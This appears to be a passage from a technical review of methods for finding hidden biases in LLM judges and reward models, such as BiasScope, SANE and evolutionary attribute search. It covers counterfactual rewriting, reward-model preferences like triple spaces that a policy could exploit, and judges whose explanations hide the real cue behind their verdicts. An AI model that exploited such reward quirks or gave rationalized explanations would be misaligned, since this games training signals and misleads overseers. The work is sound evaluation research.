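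2. The target compares the two answers, picks one and explains its choice.
3. The program keeps only the pairs in which the target picked the worse answer.
4. The target explains its mistaken reasoning again, in more depth.
5. The teacher reads the prompt, both answers and the new explanation, and names the bias behind the mistake.

After removing duplicates, the search runs the error-rate test on the new candidates. The library starts with seven biases that correspond to entries in Ye and colleagues' list of twelve: length, position, authority, compassion fade, fallacy oversight, sentiment and refinement awareness. The search uses these biases to rewrite response pairs so that the judge makes more mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 24.9% of the original RewardBench pairs and 46.4% of the rewritten ones, which gave the teacher nearly twice as many errors to analyze.

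The choice of teacher affects how many biases the search finds. For the Llama model, the search confirmed 29 biases with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Lai and colleagues argue that if teachers were simply making biases up, a weak teacher would have produced more of them. That is reassuring, but it also means that the number of biases found depends as much on the search as on the judge.

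Lai and colleagues call the second explanation "error cascading". They expect a judge that elaborates on faulty reasoning to make further errors that expose more of its biases. To test this, they ran the search with and without the elaboration step. With it, the number of confirmed biases rose from 25 to 27 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 43 to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. These gains are small and come from one comparison per model, so a different random draw of biases in step 1 might explain them.

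Judges' explanations also seem to be a poor guide to why they err. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment that attached irrelevant labels to answers. Judges consistently favoured answers labelled as new (2025) over answers labelled as old (1950). They also preferred answers attributed to a human over those attributed to an LLM, and ranked answers from an unknown source last. Their explanations never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the test to six kinds of cue, including an author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The judges rarely acknowledged a cue, even when it sharply changed their verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls this pattern rationalization bias, because both the verdict and the explanation follow the cue instead of the evidence in the text.

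Suppose a judge picks a wrong answer for its authoritative tone but explains that the answer was clearer. BiasScope's teacher may then propose a "clarity bias". The error-rate test doesn't rely on the explanation, so a bias proposed from a false explanation can still be one the judge has. The greater risk is that the search misses the tone. The teacher has both answers and might notice the tone unaided, but the explanation draws attention to clarity instead, and a second, longer explanation may only elaborate on the false reason. The biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B do include clarity, relevance and specificity, which are the sort of reasons a judge would give whatever the real cause.

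Some of the names on that list don't describe answers. "Algorithm misidentification bias" comes from a case where the judge mistook a simple primality test for the sieve of Eratosthenes. This is a mistake in the judge's reasoning, so a rewriter probably can't add it to an answer. The error-rate test for such a candidate depends on how the teacher interpreted the name.

Lai and colleagues also tried a starting library of five social biases, concerning gender, race, pronouns, culture and names, and ran one round on three judges. Length, complexity and confirmation bias turned up for all three, so the search doesn't merely return variations on its seeds. Almost none of the new candidates were social, which they take as some evidence that such biases have little effect on judges' verdicts. This inference is weak because the search discards any candidate already in its library, so it could not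 have reported the five seeds as discoveries. The search could also miss the influence of an author's gender or ethnicity if judges' explanations seldom mention it.

### Features inside the reward model

Some reward models produce scores without explanations, but researchers can examine their activations, the intermediate numbers they compute to produce a score. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these activations from a large dictionary of features while using only a few at a time, and many of these features match something a person can recognise. *SAFER* (2025) applies one to a reward model's activations on preferred and rejected answers, rates each feature's relevance to safety and keeps those with the top rating. *SteerRM* (2026) compares paired answers in different formats or styles, finds the features that respond to format and suppresses them when the reward model is in use. Both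 methods start with a subject, safety or format, and look for features that match it. An open-ended search would have to start with a feature that raises the score and work out what it detects. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ties features to attributes chosen in advance, such as length and confidence, because the decomposition alone doesn't show which feature stands for which attribute. The method therefore corrects known biases and doesn't discover new ones. Wang and colleagues tried to find undesirable features that raise the reward. They had less success than with their main method but still consider the approach viable.

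### The evaluator's specification

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, derive candidates from the specification of what an evaluator should measure, and need no record of how it has scored anything. As with the relations for concision and coverage, the same edit can call for different results from different evaluators. Formatting should make no difference to a score for faithfulness, meaning whether a summary sticks to its source, but it may rightly affect a score for professionalism. Earlier tools relied on people to work this out. In SANE an AI agent does it, guided by six general requirements. In the usual sense of the terms, they are:

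- **Monotonicity:** more of the measured quality should not bring a lower score.
- **Subadditivity:** the effect of two changes together should be no greater than the sum of their separate effects.
- **Repeatability:** the same text should get the same score each time.
- **Robustness:** irrelevant changes should not affect the score.
- **Dynamic range:** scores should spread over the scale and not bunch together.
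- **Calibration:** a score should correspond to the actual level of the quality.

The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5, reads the specification, the evaluator's code and some sample texts. It lists the abilities the evaluator needs and works out how the requirements apply to each one. This produces a set of recipes, each with an edit and its expected effect on the score. The agent then writes test cases for each recipe.

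For a toxicity scorer, one such ability is to recognise insults that contain no swearing. The agent took a neutral passage about a neighbourhood sustainability programme and added a remark that the local association functions at about the level of a daycare room. The expected relation is

s(with insult) ≥ s(without insult) − ε,

where s is the toxicity score and ε allows for random variation. This is a lenient test. A scorer that missed the insult completely would give both texts the same score and pass. The test catches only a scorer that rates the insulting version as less toxic, so by itself it can't show that the scorer has the ability in question.

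Automatic tests can go wrong in several ways, and Ludwick and Hsiao check for three of them. The recipe must fit the evaluator's purpose (A), the edited text must contain the requested change (Z), and the expected relation must hold for that particular text (I). The chance that a case is valid is the product

P(valid) = P(A) × P(Z given A) × P(I given A and Z) = 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57.

Out of 100 planned cases, about 81 come from a suitable recipe, about 57 of those also contain the right edit, and nearly all of the 57 support the expected relation. More cases fail at the edit than at any other step. GPT-5.2 makes each check three times, and the majority result counts. No person verified the results, so the figures depend on GPT-5.2's judgement, just as Wang and colleagues' results depend on their reference judge.

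Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness (JRH), an open-source tool whose human-written recipes make the same kinds of change for every evaluator, such as altering the formatting, paraphrasing or adding length. Both tools used Claude Opus 5 to write tests for five evaluators, which scored faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Each suitable recipe had ten test cases. A recipe and its valid cases form a test family, which counted as validated if at least six of the ten cases were valid.

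| | SANE | JRH |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate recipes across the five evaluators | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that fit the evaluator | 108 | 25 |
| Share of planned cases that were valid | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Validated families | 77 | 21 |
| Validated families that exposed a fault | 31 | 10 |
| Validated families if all ten cases must be valid | 22 | 14 |
| Those that exposed a fault | 8 | 7 |

SANE exposed more faults than JRH because it tried more ideas. Its tests were slightly less likely to be valid, and a smaller share of its validated families exposed a fault (40% against 48%). JRH did well where its recipes applied. For coherence, three of its four validated families exposed a fault, against four of SANE's eleven. But JRH found no faults in the professionalism and toxicity scorers, while SANE found faults in all five scorers. When all ten cases in a family had to be valid, SANE's lead shrank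 to 8 families against 7, which means many of its extra families contain some invalid tests.

A fault in this sense is also not necessarily a systematic bias. One failed case is enough for a family to count, and Ludwick and Hsiao ran each evaluator only once on each text, so some of the faults may be random errors.

The best evidence that SANE's tests measure something real comes from ranking judges. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models as judges of faithfulness, first by how many of SANE's tests they passed and then by how many of JRH's. They compared each ranking with one based on how well the judges' scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a benchmark with human labels. The rank correlation with FaithBench, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.852 for SANE, which would be very unlikely by chance, and 0.100 for JRH. Good and bad judges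 passed JRH's tests at similarly high rates, so those tests may have been too easy. JRH also had only 55 valid cases to SANE's 165, which makes its ranking less precise. The comparison covers only faithfulness, because JRH's recipes suited that criterion and a human-labelled benchmark existed for it.

SANE's agent writes its own test material, so it can try things that don't appear in any sampled answer, such as a polite insult in a report on a council meeting. But the agent gets its ideas from the evaluator's specification, and an evaluator can acquire preferences unrelated to it. For example, an agent that read a description of the "Nerdy" personality would have had no particular reason to test for a preference for goblins.

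## Making pairs of responses that differ in one feature

A candidate from any of these sources is a guess that an attribute raises the target's score. Answers with the attribute usually differ from answers without it in other ways that could also explain the score, so the search tests the guess on counterfactual pairs. Wang and colleagues' R(A) measures the attribute's own effect only if the two answers in each pair differ in nothing else. Language models write the pairs, so the result depends on how well they keep the rest of the answer unchanged.

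### What the rewriter must preserve

Wang and colleagues give the rewriter the user's prompt, the original answer and the attribute to add. They ask for a minimal, targeted change and list what must stay the same. By default, the list includes the approximate length, style and tone. For tests of formatting, it also includes the factual content and all other formatting. The rewriter must also leave any mistakes or harmful content in place unless the attribute requires a change, because correcting an error while adding a heading would make the heading look valuable.

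The following pair comes from the prompts about conspiracy theories. The user wants the assistant to confirm that aircraft trails are a cover for population control.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Without the attribute | "I can't help with that." |
| With the attribute | The same sentence, then "If this is causing you distress, consider speaking with a mental health professional." |

The edit is about as small as it could be, but it changes more than one feature. It lengthens the answer from 5 words to 18 and adds advice to a bare refusal. If the score rises, the target may be rewarding the suggestion of professional help, or it may reward almost any second sentence after such a curt reply.

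Another attribute, "describes common mistakes or oversights that lead to discovery of the activity", has a worse version of this problem. In one pair, the user asks how to get into a sold-out concert without a ticket, and the original answer refuses. The edited answer still refuses but adds that nervous behaviour and mismatched identification tend to give people away, which is part of what the user wanted. A reward model that prefers compliance to refusal would therefore score the edited answer higher. Wang and colleagues' default list of instructions for the rewriter doesn't include preserving whether the answer refuses. They added that condition only for a separate test of invented facts.

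They limit side effects in two other ways. The search discourages candidates that would need major changes to an answer, and the final tests use three rewriters: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The search rounds use only GPT-5-mini, to save money. If only one rewriter tends to add a friendly phrase, the effect should appear only in its pairs. Using three rewriters does not help when all three produce the same side effect, and any of them would have lengthened the curt refusal.

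### Four checks on the pairs

Wang and colleagues ran four checks on the edits for their 17 final candidates.

The first check was whether the rewritten answers had the intended attribute. For 16 of the 17 attributes, GPT-5-mini found it in more than 90% of the answers, with a high of 99.9%. The exception, at 77.3%, was "long, multi-sentence bullets or paragraphs" in lists of ideas for TikTok videos. The instructions probably conflicted here, since it is hard to lengthen every bullet and keep the answer roughly the same length.

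This attribute also appeared in 29.7% of the original answers. That matters because Wang and colleagues' definition calls for two edits of each answer, one to add the attribute and one to remove it. To save money they skip the removal and use the original as the answer without the attribute. Suppose the attribute adds d points wherever it appears and nothing else changes. The measured bias strength is then

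R(A) = d × (share with the attribute after rewriting − share before)
= d × (0.773 − 0.297) ≈ 0.48d,

so the test would show less than half of the real effect. For triple spaces, which went from 0% to 99.2%, almost nothing is lost. A low presence rate is therefore more likely to hide a bias than to create a false one, although a failed rewrite may still have changed something else that affects the score.

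The second check was whether the three rewriters agreed. The score changes that any two of them produced on the same answers were clearly correlated. Third, GPT-5-mini rated each edit from 1 to 10 for how little it changed besides the attribute, and the vast majority scored 9 or 10. Fourth, an LLM looked at a random sample of response pairs and guessed which attribute the rewriter had added. A second LLM compared each guess with the true description and nearly always found that they meant the same thing.

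These results make careless rewriting unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against small, regular side effects. GPT-5-mini graded some of its own edits, and its rubric allows an 8 or 9 for an edit with minor unnecessary changes. The guessing check shows that the attribute is the most noticeable difference between the answers, but a less noticeable difference could still be what changes the score. For the pair in the table above, any reader would guess the advice about mental health, even if the extra length was what changed the target's score.

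### Changes nobody asked for

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how much a side effect of rewriting can matter. They tested whether the reward model FsfairX scores an IMDB film review differently if it starts with a vowel, which it almost certainly doesn't. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to switch whether it started with a vowel. They told GPT-4o to change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos.

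One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o removed the opening "It", which left a review starting with "Great", and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs two points, when the whole difference comes from the spelling. Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the review a second time to restore the attribute, and to compare the two rewrites. Write f₋(y) for answer y with the attribute removed and f₊(y) for the answer with it added. For an answer that starts out with the attribute, the two estimates are

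single rewrite: r(q, y) − r(q, f₋(y)) = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
double rewrite: r(q, f₊(f₋(y))) − r(q, f₋(y)) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

GPT-4o rewrote both answers in the second comparison, so both have correct spelling and the typos don't affect the comparison. Over the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. The error isn't always so large, since single rewrites also gave estimates near zero in a second experiment, which tested whether length affects a sentiment classifier.

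Wang and colleagues take a shortcut by using the original answer in each pair, so theirs is a single-rewrite method. They tell the rewriter to leave mistakes alone, but GPT-4o had a similar instruction. The answers they rewrite come from language models and probably contain few typos, so other kinds of tidying are the greater risk.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives the right result on average if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and if the target scores those side effects separately from the attribute. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. There is some evidence against the first condition. In a test on 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini add attributes to some answers and remove them from others. On a 10-point scale for minimal editing, additions averaged 9.38 and removals 7.97,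 and a second LLM judge also rated the removals lower. Adding an attribute can be as simple as inserting a sentence, but the rewriter may have to rebuild an answer to remove a habit that runs through it.

He et al. improved the removals by having an LLM first quote the passages that show the attribute, so that the rewriter could change only those passages. The average for removals rose to 9.32. Their procedure also drops attributes that don't clearly distinguish the two answers, so some of the gain may come from avoiding hard cases.

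Even well-rated procedures can produce pairs that differ in two ways. In one example from He and colleagues, a muddled answer about waves ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. To add an invitation to clarify the question, the rewriter replaced this ending with a sensible question about which type of wave the user meant. The score rose from −4.16 to −1.69, but the edit had both added the attribute and removed a nonsensical question. Older test sets have similar problems. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses a set of GPT-4 rewrites meant to add rich formatting or references, and warns that they can also rephrase or expand the answer.

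### Rewriting only the wrong answer

In BiasScope, the teacher rewrites only the wrong answer, and the judge never compares an answer with its own edited version. Anything the teacher does to make the wrong answer more appealing therefore counts towards the bias under test. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) instead uses one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to edit both answers in a pair, which should spread any general polish more evenly.

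The teacher also has more freedom than Wang and colleagues' rewriters. Lai and colleagues require it to keep the final answer word for word and, unless the bias concerns length, to keep the response about the same length. But it may freely edit the reasoning before the final answer, and they instruct it to produce a result with "clarity, logical flow, persuasiveness". A wrong answer with clearer and more persuasive reasoning would probably fool more judges, whichever bias the teacher was supposed to add.

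Lai and colleagues tested two other explanations for the extra errors. One is that the teacher had accidentally turned wrong answers into right ones. GPT-OSS-120B checked whether the two answers in each pair agreed, and found that they did in 40 of 610 original pairs (6.6%) and 157 of 1,838 rewritten pairs (8.5%). Each original pair is supposed to have one right answer and one wrong one, so the 6.6% presumably reflects faulty labels or mistakes by the checker. The relevant figure is therefore the increase of about two points. A judge might choose either of two right answers, so this increase would add at most about one point to its error rate.

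The confirmed biases raised the seven judges' error rates by 4.5 to 10.8 points on average, far more than changed answers could explain. The check is less reassuring for individual biases, because BiasScope accepts any rise in the error rate. It confirmed "moral licensing" for Qwen3-8B after the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, which a few accidentally corrected answers could have caused.

### How much of the effect was length

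The other explanation is that the rewritten answers were longer. Lai and colleagues examined this on RewardBench, because truncating answers on JudgeBench would interfere too much with the judge's decision. They took the wrong answers that the teacher had rewritten with biases from the library and truncated them to roughly their original length. For comparison, they did the same with answers the teacher had rewritten only to show length bias. The table gives error rates for two judges and the average length of the wrong answers in tokens (words or pieces of words).

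| Wrong answer | Llama-3.1-8B: error | Length | Mistral-7B: error | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 183 | 34.7% | 210 |
| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4% | 241 | 54.7% | 276 |
| The same, truncated | 27.9% | 170 | 36.1% | 196 |
| Rewritten for length only | 58.5% | 375 | 65.7% | 426 |
| The same, truncated | 24.6% | 175 | 29.9% | 199 |

Rewriting the answers with various biases made them almost a third longer and raised the error rate by 21.5 percentage points for Llama and 20.0 for Mistral. After truncation, the increase was only 3.0 points for Llama and 1.4 for Mistral. This suggests that length accounted for most of the effect, about 86% for Llama and 93% for Mistral.

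Lai and colleagues conclude instead that length is not the key factor, because after truncation the answers with various biases still caused more errors than the originals, while the answers rewritten for length did not. The two kinds of truncated answer differ by 3.3 points for Llama and 6.2 for Mistral. Since both kinds had been rewritten and then truncated, this difference is the best evidence in the table that the content of the rewrites mattered too.

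Truncation is also a crude way to control for length. It removes the end of an answer, where the teacher may have put the biased content, and an answer that stops mid-sentence looks worse to a judge for reasons unrelated to any bias. Mistral made fewer errors on the truncated length-only answers than on the originals (29.9% against 34.7%), so truncation probably does lower an answer's rating. If so, the truncated figures understate the effect of the content.

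Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that an attempt to remove length as a clue to the correct answer in RewardBench had reversed the clue, so that the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge that prefers long answers is therefore at a disadvantage on RewardBench, and shortening the wrong answers would reduce that disadvantage.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase in error rates came from length and how much from content. Length probably mattered, since error rates fell almost to their original level, but these data don't rule out the other biases. Length may matter less when BiasScope confirms its candidate biases. When Lai and colleagues later used ten of the biases to build a harder version of JudgeBench, the new wrong answers were only 8.4% longer than the old ones.

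### The neutral rewrite

A more informative control would be a neutral rewrite. The same teacher would rewrite the same wrong answers under the same instructions, including the request for clarity and persuasiveness, but with no bias to add. The rise in the error rate would then split into two parts:

Err(biased) − Err(original) = [Err(neutral) − Err(original)] + [Err(biased) − Err(neutral)].

The first bracket is the effect of having this teacher rewrite an answer, and the second is what the named bias adds. In the earlier example, a judge's error rate rises from 40% to 47% after the teacher makes the wrong answers sound more novel. If neutral rewrites produce 46% errors, rewriting alone accounts for six of the seven points and novelty for one. If neutral rewrites produce 41% errors, novelty accounts for six. BiasScope reports only the 40% and 47% error rates, and would accept novelty as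 a bias in either case.

The control would add little work, because BiasScope already has the teacher rewrite all 620 wrong answers in JudgeBench for every candidate, and one extra set of neutral rewrites could serve for all the candidates. The tester could also control for length, without cutting off the end of an answer, by asking for neutral rewrites as long as the biased ones.

Instead of using a neutral rewrite as a control, Lai and colleagues rely on their finding that stronger teachers generally confirmed more biases. But a stronger teacher probably also writes more persuasive wrong answers, which would raise error rates for every candidate bias. Comparing teachers can't separate real biases from this general increase in persuasiveness, but a neutral rewrite could.

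Chen and colleagues make the general case for such controls. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond the evidence, using seven kinds of edit that change how far a claim reaches and five that change only its wording. Human annotators decided which way each edit should move the verdict, and the models that wrote, checked and judged the edits came from three separate families. If the test had included only edits that change a claim's reach, a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have looked perfectly sensitive to meaning. At settings where the judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after a wording edit, they changed only 31.9% after an edit to the claim's reach. In a bias search the two kinds of edit swap roles, but the same reasoning applies, because a judge that is easily swayed by any rewriting would appear to have every bias tested.

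### Attributes that cannot change alone

Some attributes can't be added to a response without changing others. BiasScope found "elaboration", "explanation" and "educational value" biases in Qwen3-8B, and it is hard to see how a teacher could add any of these without making the answer longer. Comparison with a neutral rewrite of the same length would show whether they affect the judge's preference beyond the effect of length, but not which of the three names is right, since an answer that explains more is usually also more elaborate and more educational.

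Invented detail is harder to isolate, because adding a false fact means adding a claim, which also makes the answer more specific and seem more helpful. In one of Wang and colleagues' pairs, the assistant says it cannot verify something about a video game. The rewriter was supposed to add a short quotation from an official source, and did so by attributing the assistant's own statement to the game's studio. This added a false quotation but also changed who was unable to verify the information.

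A tester can compare an invented detail with a true one of the same length and specificity. If the target rewards both equally, it is rewarding detail and failing to detect that some of it is false. This comparison only works for prompts about real events, because there are no true details to add about an event that never happened, and a preference found with real events might not hold for invented ones. In their test of invented facts, Wang and colleagues told the rewriter to preserve length, tone and whether the answer refuses. This rules out some explanations, but the target could still be rewarding specificity.

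Removing a hedge changes what an answer claims, even when the edit looks like a matter of style, as in He and colleagues' example, where "can expect" becomes "should expect". Chen and colleagues kept hedging off their list of harmless edits for this reason. They distinguish the scope of a claim (how many situations it covers) from its strength (how firmly it commits to them). Changing "may improve performance" to "improves performance" makes a stronger claim, which needs better evidence. All seven judges were less likely to notice an increase in strength than an increase in scope, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. A reference judge with this weakness could easily overlook an overconfident answer, and the search would then drop a real bias.

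Removing the hedge from an answer of 70% makes it more useful if 70% is correct and more misleading if it is wrong. A useful test would therefore remove hedges from correct and incorrect answers separately. An evaluator could reasonably give the firmer version a higher score when the answer is correct, but doing so when the answer is incorrect would show that it rewards misleading confidence.

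## Refining candidates over repeated rounds

A search starts with guesses, many of them wrong or badly worded. After scoring each guess with counterfactual pairs, the search can use the scores to choose which guesses to keep and what to try next. But each further round costs money, and there is little evidence so far that several rounds work better than making more guesses at the start.

### Selecting and varying candidates

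Wang and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm, a procedure that repeatedly tests a population of candidates, keeps the best and varies them. The first round starts with the 64 initial candidates, and each round runs as follows:

1. **Remove duplicates.** An LLM groups the current candidates by meaning and keeps one from each group. (Wang and colleagues found this more accurate than using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.)
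2. **Draw prompts.** The program takes a new random sample of the topic's prompts, 16 in the first round and 32 in later ones.
3. **Score with the target.** A rewriter adds each attribute to existing answers, and the target's scores give R(A).
4. **Filter.** The program drops the candidates with the lowest R(A), up to 40% of them, but spares any above 0.
5. **Score with the reference judge.** The judge compares the pairs for the remaining candidates, which gives J(A). The program drops those with the highest J(A), up to 30%, but spares any below 0.5.
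6. **Select.** The program keeps the 16 candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, or 10 in the last round.
7. **Vary.** An LLM that sees each survivor's history and the rest of the population writes four variations of it. Survivors and variations go back to step 1 together.

The reward model scores the candidates first because calls to the reference judge are the main expense. The search runs five rounds of scoring and varies the candidates after each of the first four, so it proposes 64 + 4 × (16 × 4) = 320 candidates for each topic. The ten remaining candidates go on to final validation.

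The Pareto frontier is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if its R(A) is at least as high, its J(A) is at least as low, and at least one of the two is strictly better. The program takes the whole frontier as the first wave, removes it, takes the frontier of the remaining candidates as the second wave, and so on. The table shows the waves for five invented candidates.

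| Candidate | R(A) | J(A) | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the question | 2.0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Repeats the question | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Contains a typo | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Adds a disclaimer | 0.8 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Ends with a slogan | 0.5 | 0.40 | 3 |

Repeating the question dominates the disclaimer, because the target rates it higher and the judge rates it lower. It doesn't dominate the typo, which the judge rates even lower. With room for four candidates, the program would keep the first wave and the disclaimer. With room for only two, it would keep the two from the first wave with the highest R(A) and drop the typo.

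With this method, the searcher doesn't have to decide how many points of reward are worth a given drop in the judge's win rate. The method also keeps some candidates that do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

### From spelling errors to triple spaces

Wang and colleagues found the triple-space preference on prompts asking for the assistant's political opinions, and traced the earlier candidates it came from. The preference began with a typo in one sampled answer, and its history shows why it can help to keep lopsided candidates.

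| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor typos or misspellings | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Some words doubled or repeated | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two attributes aren't biases, since the target penalised them. It penalised doubled words more than spelling errors. But the judge never preferred an answer with doubled words, so J(A) was 0, the lowest possible value, and only another candidate with the same J(A) could have dominated this one. That is probably why it survived. A search that required a positive R(A) in every round would have dropped this line of candidates at the start.

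The last step roughly halved R(A) but also brought J(A) close to 0, so neither spacing attribute dominates the other. The two scores come from different samples of at most 32 prompts, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

Ordinary answers almost never contain triple spaces, so the search had found an attribute that was essentially absent from its samples. It could do so because the samples contained something related and each intermediate attribute survived selection. The search would need a similar path to find a preference for goblins. It might start from an answer that called a software bug a mischievous creature, but it would be unlikely to find the preference if all the answers from the six models were matter-of-fact.

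One lineage chosen for its surprising result doesn't show that repeated rounds were necessary. An LLM asked for four variations on typos might well have suggested extra spacing immediately.

### Many rounds or one

To test whether the rounds help, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of spending the same 320 candidates.

| | Deep | Medium | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of scoring | 5 | 3 | 1 |
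| Candidates in the first round | 64 | 64 | 320 |
| Variations of each survivor | 4 | 8 | None |
| Total proposed | 320 | 320 | 320 |

In the flat search, an LLM wrote four variations of each of the 64 initial candidates before any candidate had a score. The other two searches varied only candidates that had already scored well.

Six of the 20 topics produced attributes that passed the final validation. The deep search did best on these topics, followed by the medium one and then the flat one. Wang and colleagues judged this partly from plots of R(A) against J(A) and partly from a measure they call diversity-adjusted bias strength, or DABS. A simple total of bias strengths would reward a search for finding one bias under several names, and DABS reduces the credit for near-duplicates. It works on the validated attributes whose J(A) is below a chosen threshold, sorted from the highest R(A)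 to the lowest:

DABS = Σᵢ R(Aᵢ) × (1 − the greatest similarity between Aᵢ and any attribute above it).

The similarity comes from the embeddings of the two descriptions, and is close to 1 when they mean nearly the same thing. The first attribute has nothing above it and counts in full. In this invented example, all three attributes are below the threshold:

| Attribute | R(A) | Greatest similarity to one above | Contribution |
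|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | 2.0 | – | 2.0 |
| Extra spacing between words | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 |

The DABS is 2.95, while the plain total is 4.5. If extra spacing had a J(A) of 0.22 and the threshold were 0.2, it would drop out and the DABS would be 2.80. Wang and colleagues calculated the DABS for every threshold from 0 to 0.5, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single threshold.

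The measure is less suitable for ranking searches because finding another attribute can lower a search's score. Suppose a search finds two unrelated attributes, each with a strength of 1.0, and scores 2.0. It then finds a third with a strength of 1.1 whose description has a similarity of 0.7 to both. The new attribute goes to the top of the list, the other two now add only 0.3 each, and the total falls to 1.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.7.

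The larger problem is that Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, because of the cost. They say in the abstract that they "show evidence" that evolutionary iteration beats a flat search, but they add in the paper that rigorous conclusions would need more independent runs. The trend was roughly consistent across six topics, which is more convincing than a single comparison, but with only one run per topic it could still be misleading.

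Even if the result holds, it may be partly due to retesting rather than better ideas. The flat search picks its final ten from 320 candidates after testing each once on 32 prompts, so some of the ten will have scored well by luck and fail validation. The deep search retests its survivors on a new sample in every round, so a lucky candidate has more chances to drop out. To separate the two effects, a flat search could set aside part of its budget to retest its best candidates.

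Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, show how much this kind of luck can matter. They compared methods that search for a good sequence of LLM calls to solve competition mathematics problems. Each method chose its winning sequence using three evaluations. When they evaluated the winning sequences ten times, accuracy on the problems used for selection fell. Every automatically chosen sequence also did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote among several answers.

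### Evidence from program search

Researchers have tested repeated refinement more thoroughly in program search, where an LLM writes and revises computer programs to maximise a score. Gideoni and colleagues compared search methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each. Plain independent sampling matched or beat an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve on four of the problems. A second simple method, which gives the LLM a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

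Comparing evolution with independent sampling at an equal number of candidates can also overstate evolution's advantage. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysed 600 logged runs covering five tasks and three evolutionary methods. Refining a program took 5.7 times as many tokens, on average, as generating one independently, because the prompt for a refinement also contains earlier programs. With equal tokens, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, evolution won by 23% to 28%, and all three involved the same geometry problem, on which editing a good solution kept producing better ones. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so more tokens might have widened its lead.

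The sixfold difference in cost probably doesn't carry over to bias searches. An attribute is one sentence, so adding its ancestors makes the prompt only a little longer, and most of the money goes on testing. The cost of Wang and colleagues' three configurations can be compared by counting how many times each tests an attribute on a prompt, ignoring any duplicates that drop out:

deep: 64 × 16 + 4 × (64 + 16) × 32 = 11,264
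medium: 64 × 16 + 2 × (128 + 16) × 32 = 10,240
flat: 320 × 32 = 10,240.

The deep search therefore did about 10% more testing, mostly because it retested surviving candidates. This advantage is hardly enough to explain the result. The flat search does have the practical benefit that all its tests can run at the same time.

The best balance between depth and breadth may also change with the budget. An earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), varied both the number of independent runs and the length of each run. On a task about planning data transfers, one method came last of three when each had a single run, and first when each had 40 runs and kept its best result. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, one method did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and another with 36 runs of 22 steps. So the order Wang and colleagues observed at 320 candidates might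 not hold at 100 or 3,000.

### A library that grows

BiasScope also works in rounds. It adds confirmed biases to its library so that the teacher's rewrites in the next round can lead the target into different mistakes. It doesn't edit candidates to make them stronger or have them compete for places, and it doesn't remove biases from the library.

Before testing the new names, the teacher compares them in pairs, with one another and with the library, and merges those that mean the same thing. The number of pairs grows quickly, and 50 names already make 1,225. The search stops when a round confirms nothing new, or after four rounds, a limit that Lai and colleagues set because of the computation required.

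For Qwen3-8B, the first round confirmed nine biases, the second four, the third one and the fourth none. Lai and colleagues see this kind of decline as convergence, but the names show that the merging was imperfect, so the number of distinct biases is probably lower than 14. The first round confirmed an "educational value bias" and the second an "educational bias", which raised the judge's error rate to 45.7% and 46.7% respectively. "Information bias" and "actionable information bias" were also confirmed, as was length bias, which was in the library from the start.

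Lai and colleagues also tried postponing the error-rate test until the last round. Testing in every round confirmed 29 biases for Llama-3.1-8B and 27 for Qwen2.5-7B, while testing only at the end confirmed 27 and 21. Testing at the end may have confirmed fewer because it lets unconfirmed biases into the library, so some of the rewriting in later rounds is wasted on biases that don't mislead the target. The two sets of biases were about equally strong, with average error rates within 0.3 points of each other for both judges. Lai and colleagues used fixed random seeds, so a rerun should give the same counts, but a different seed might change them as much as the timing of the test did.

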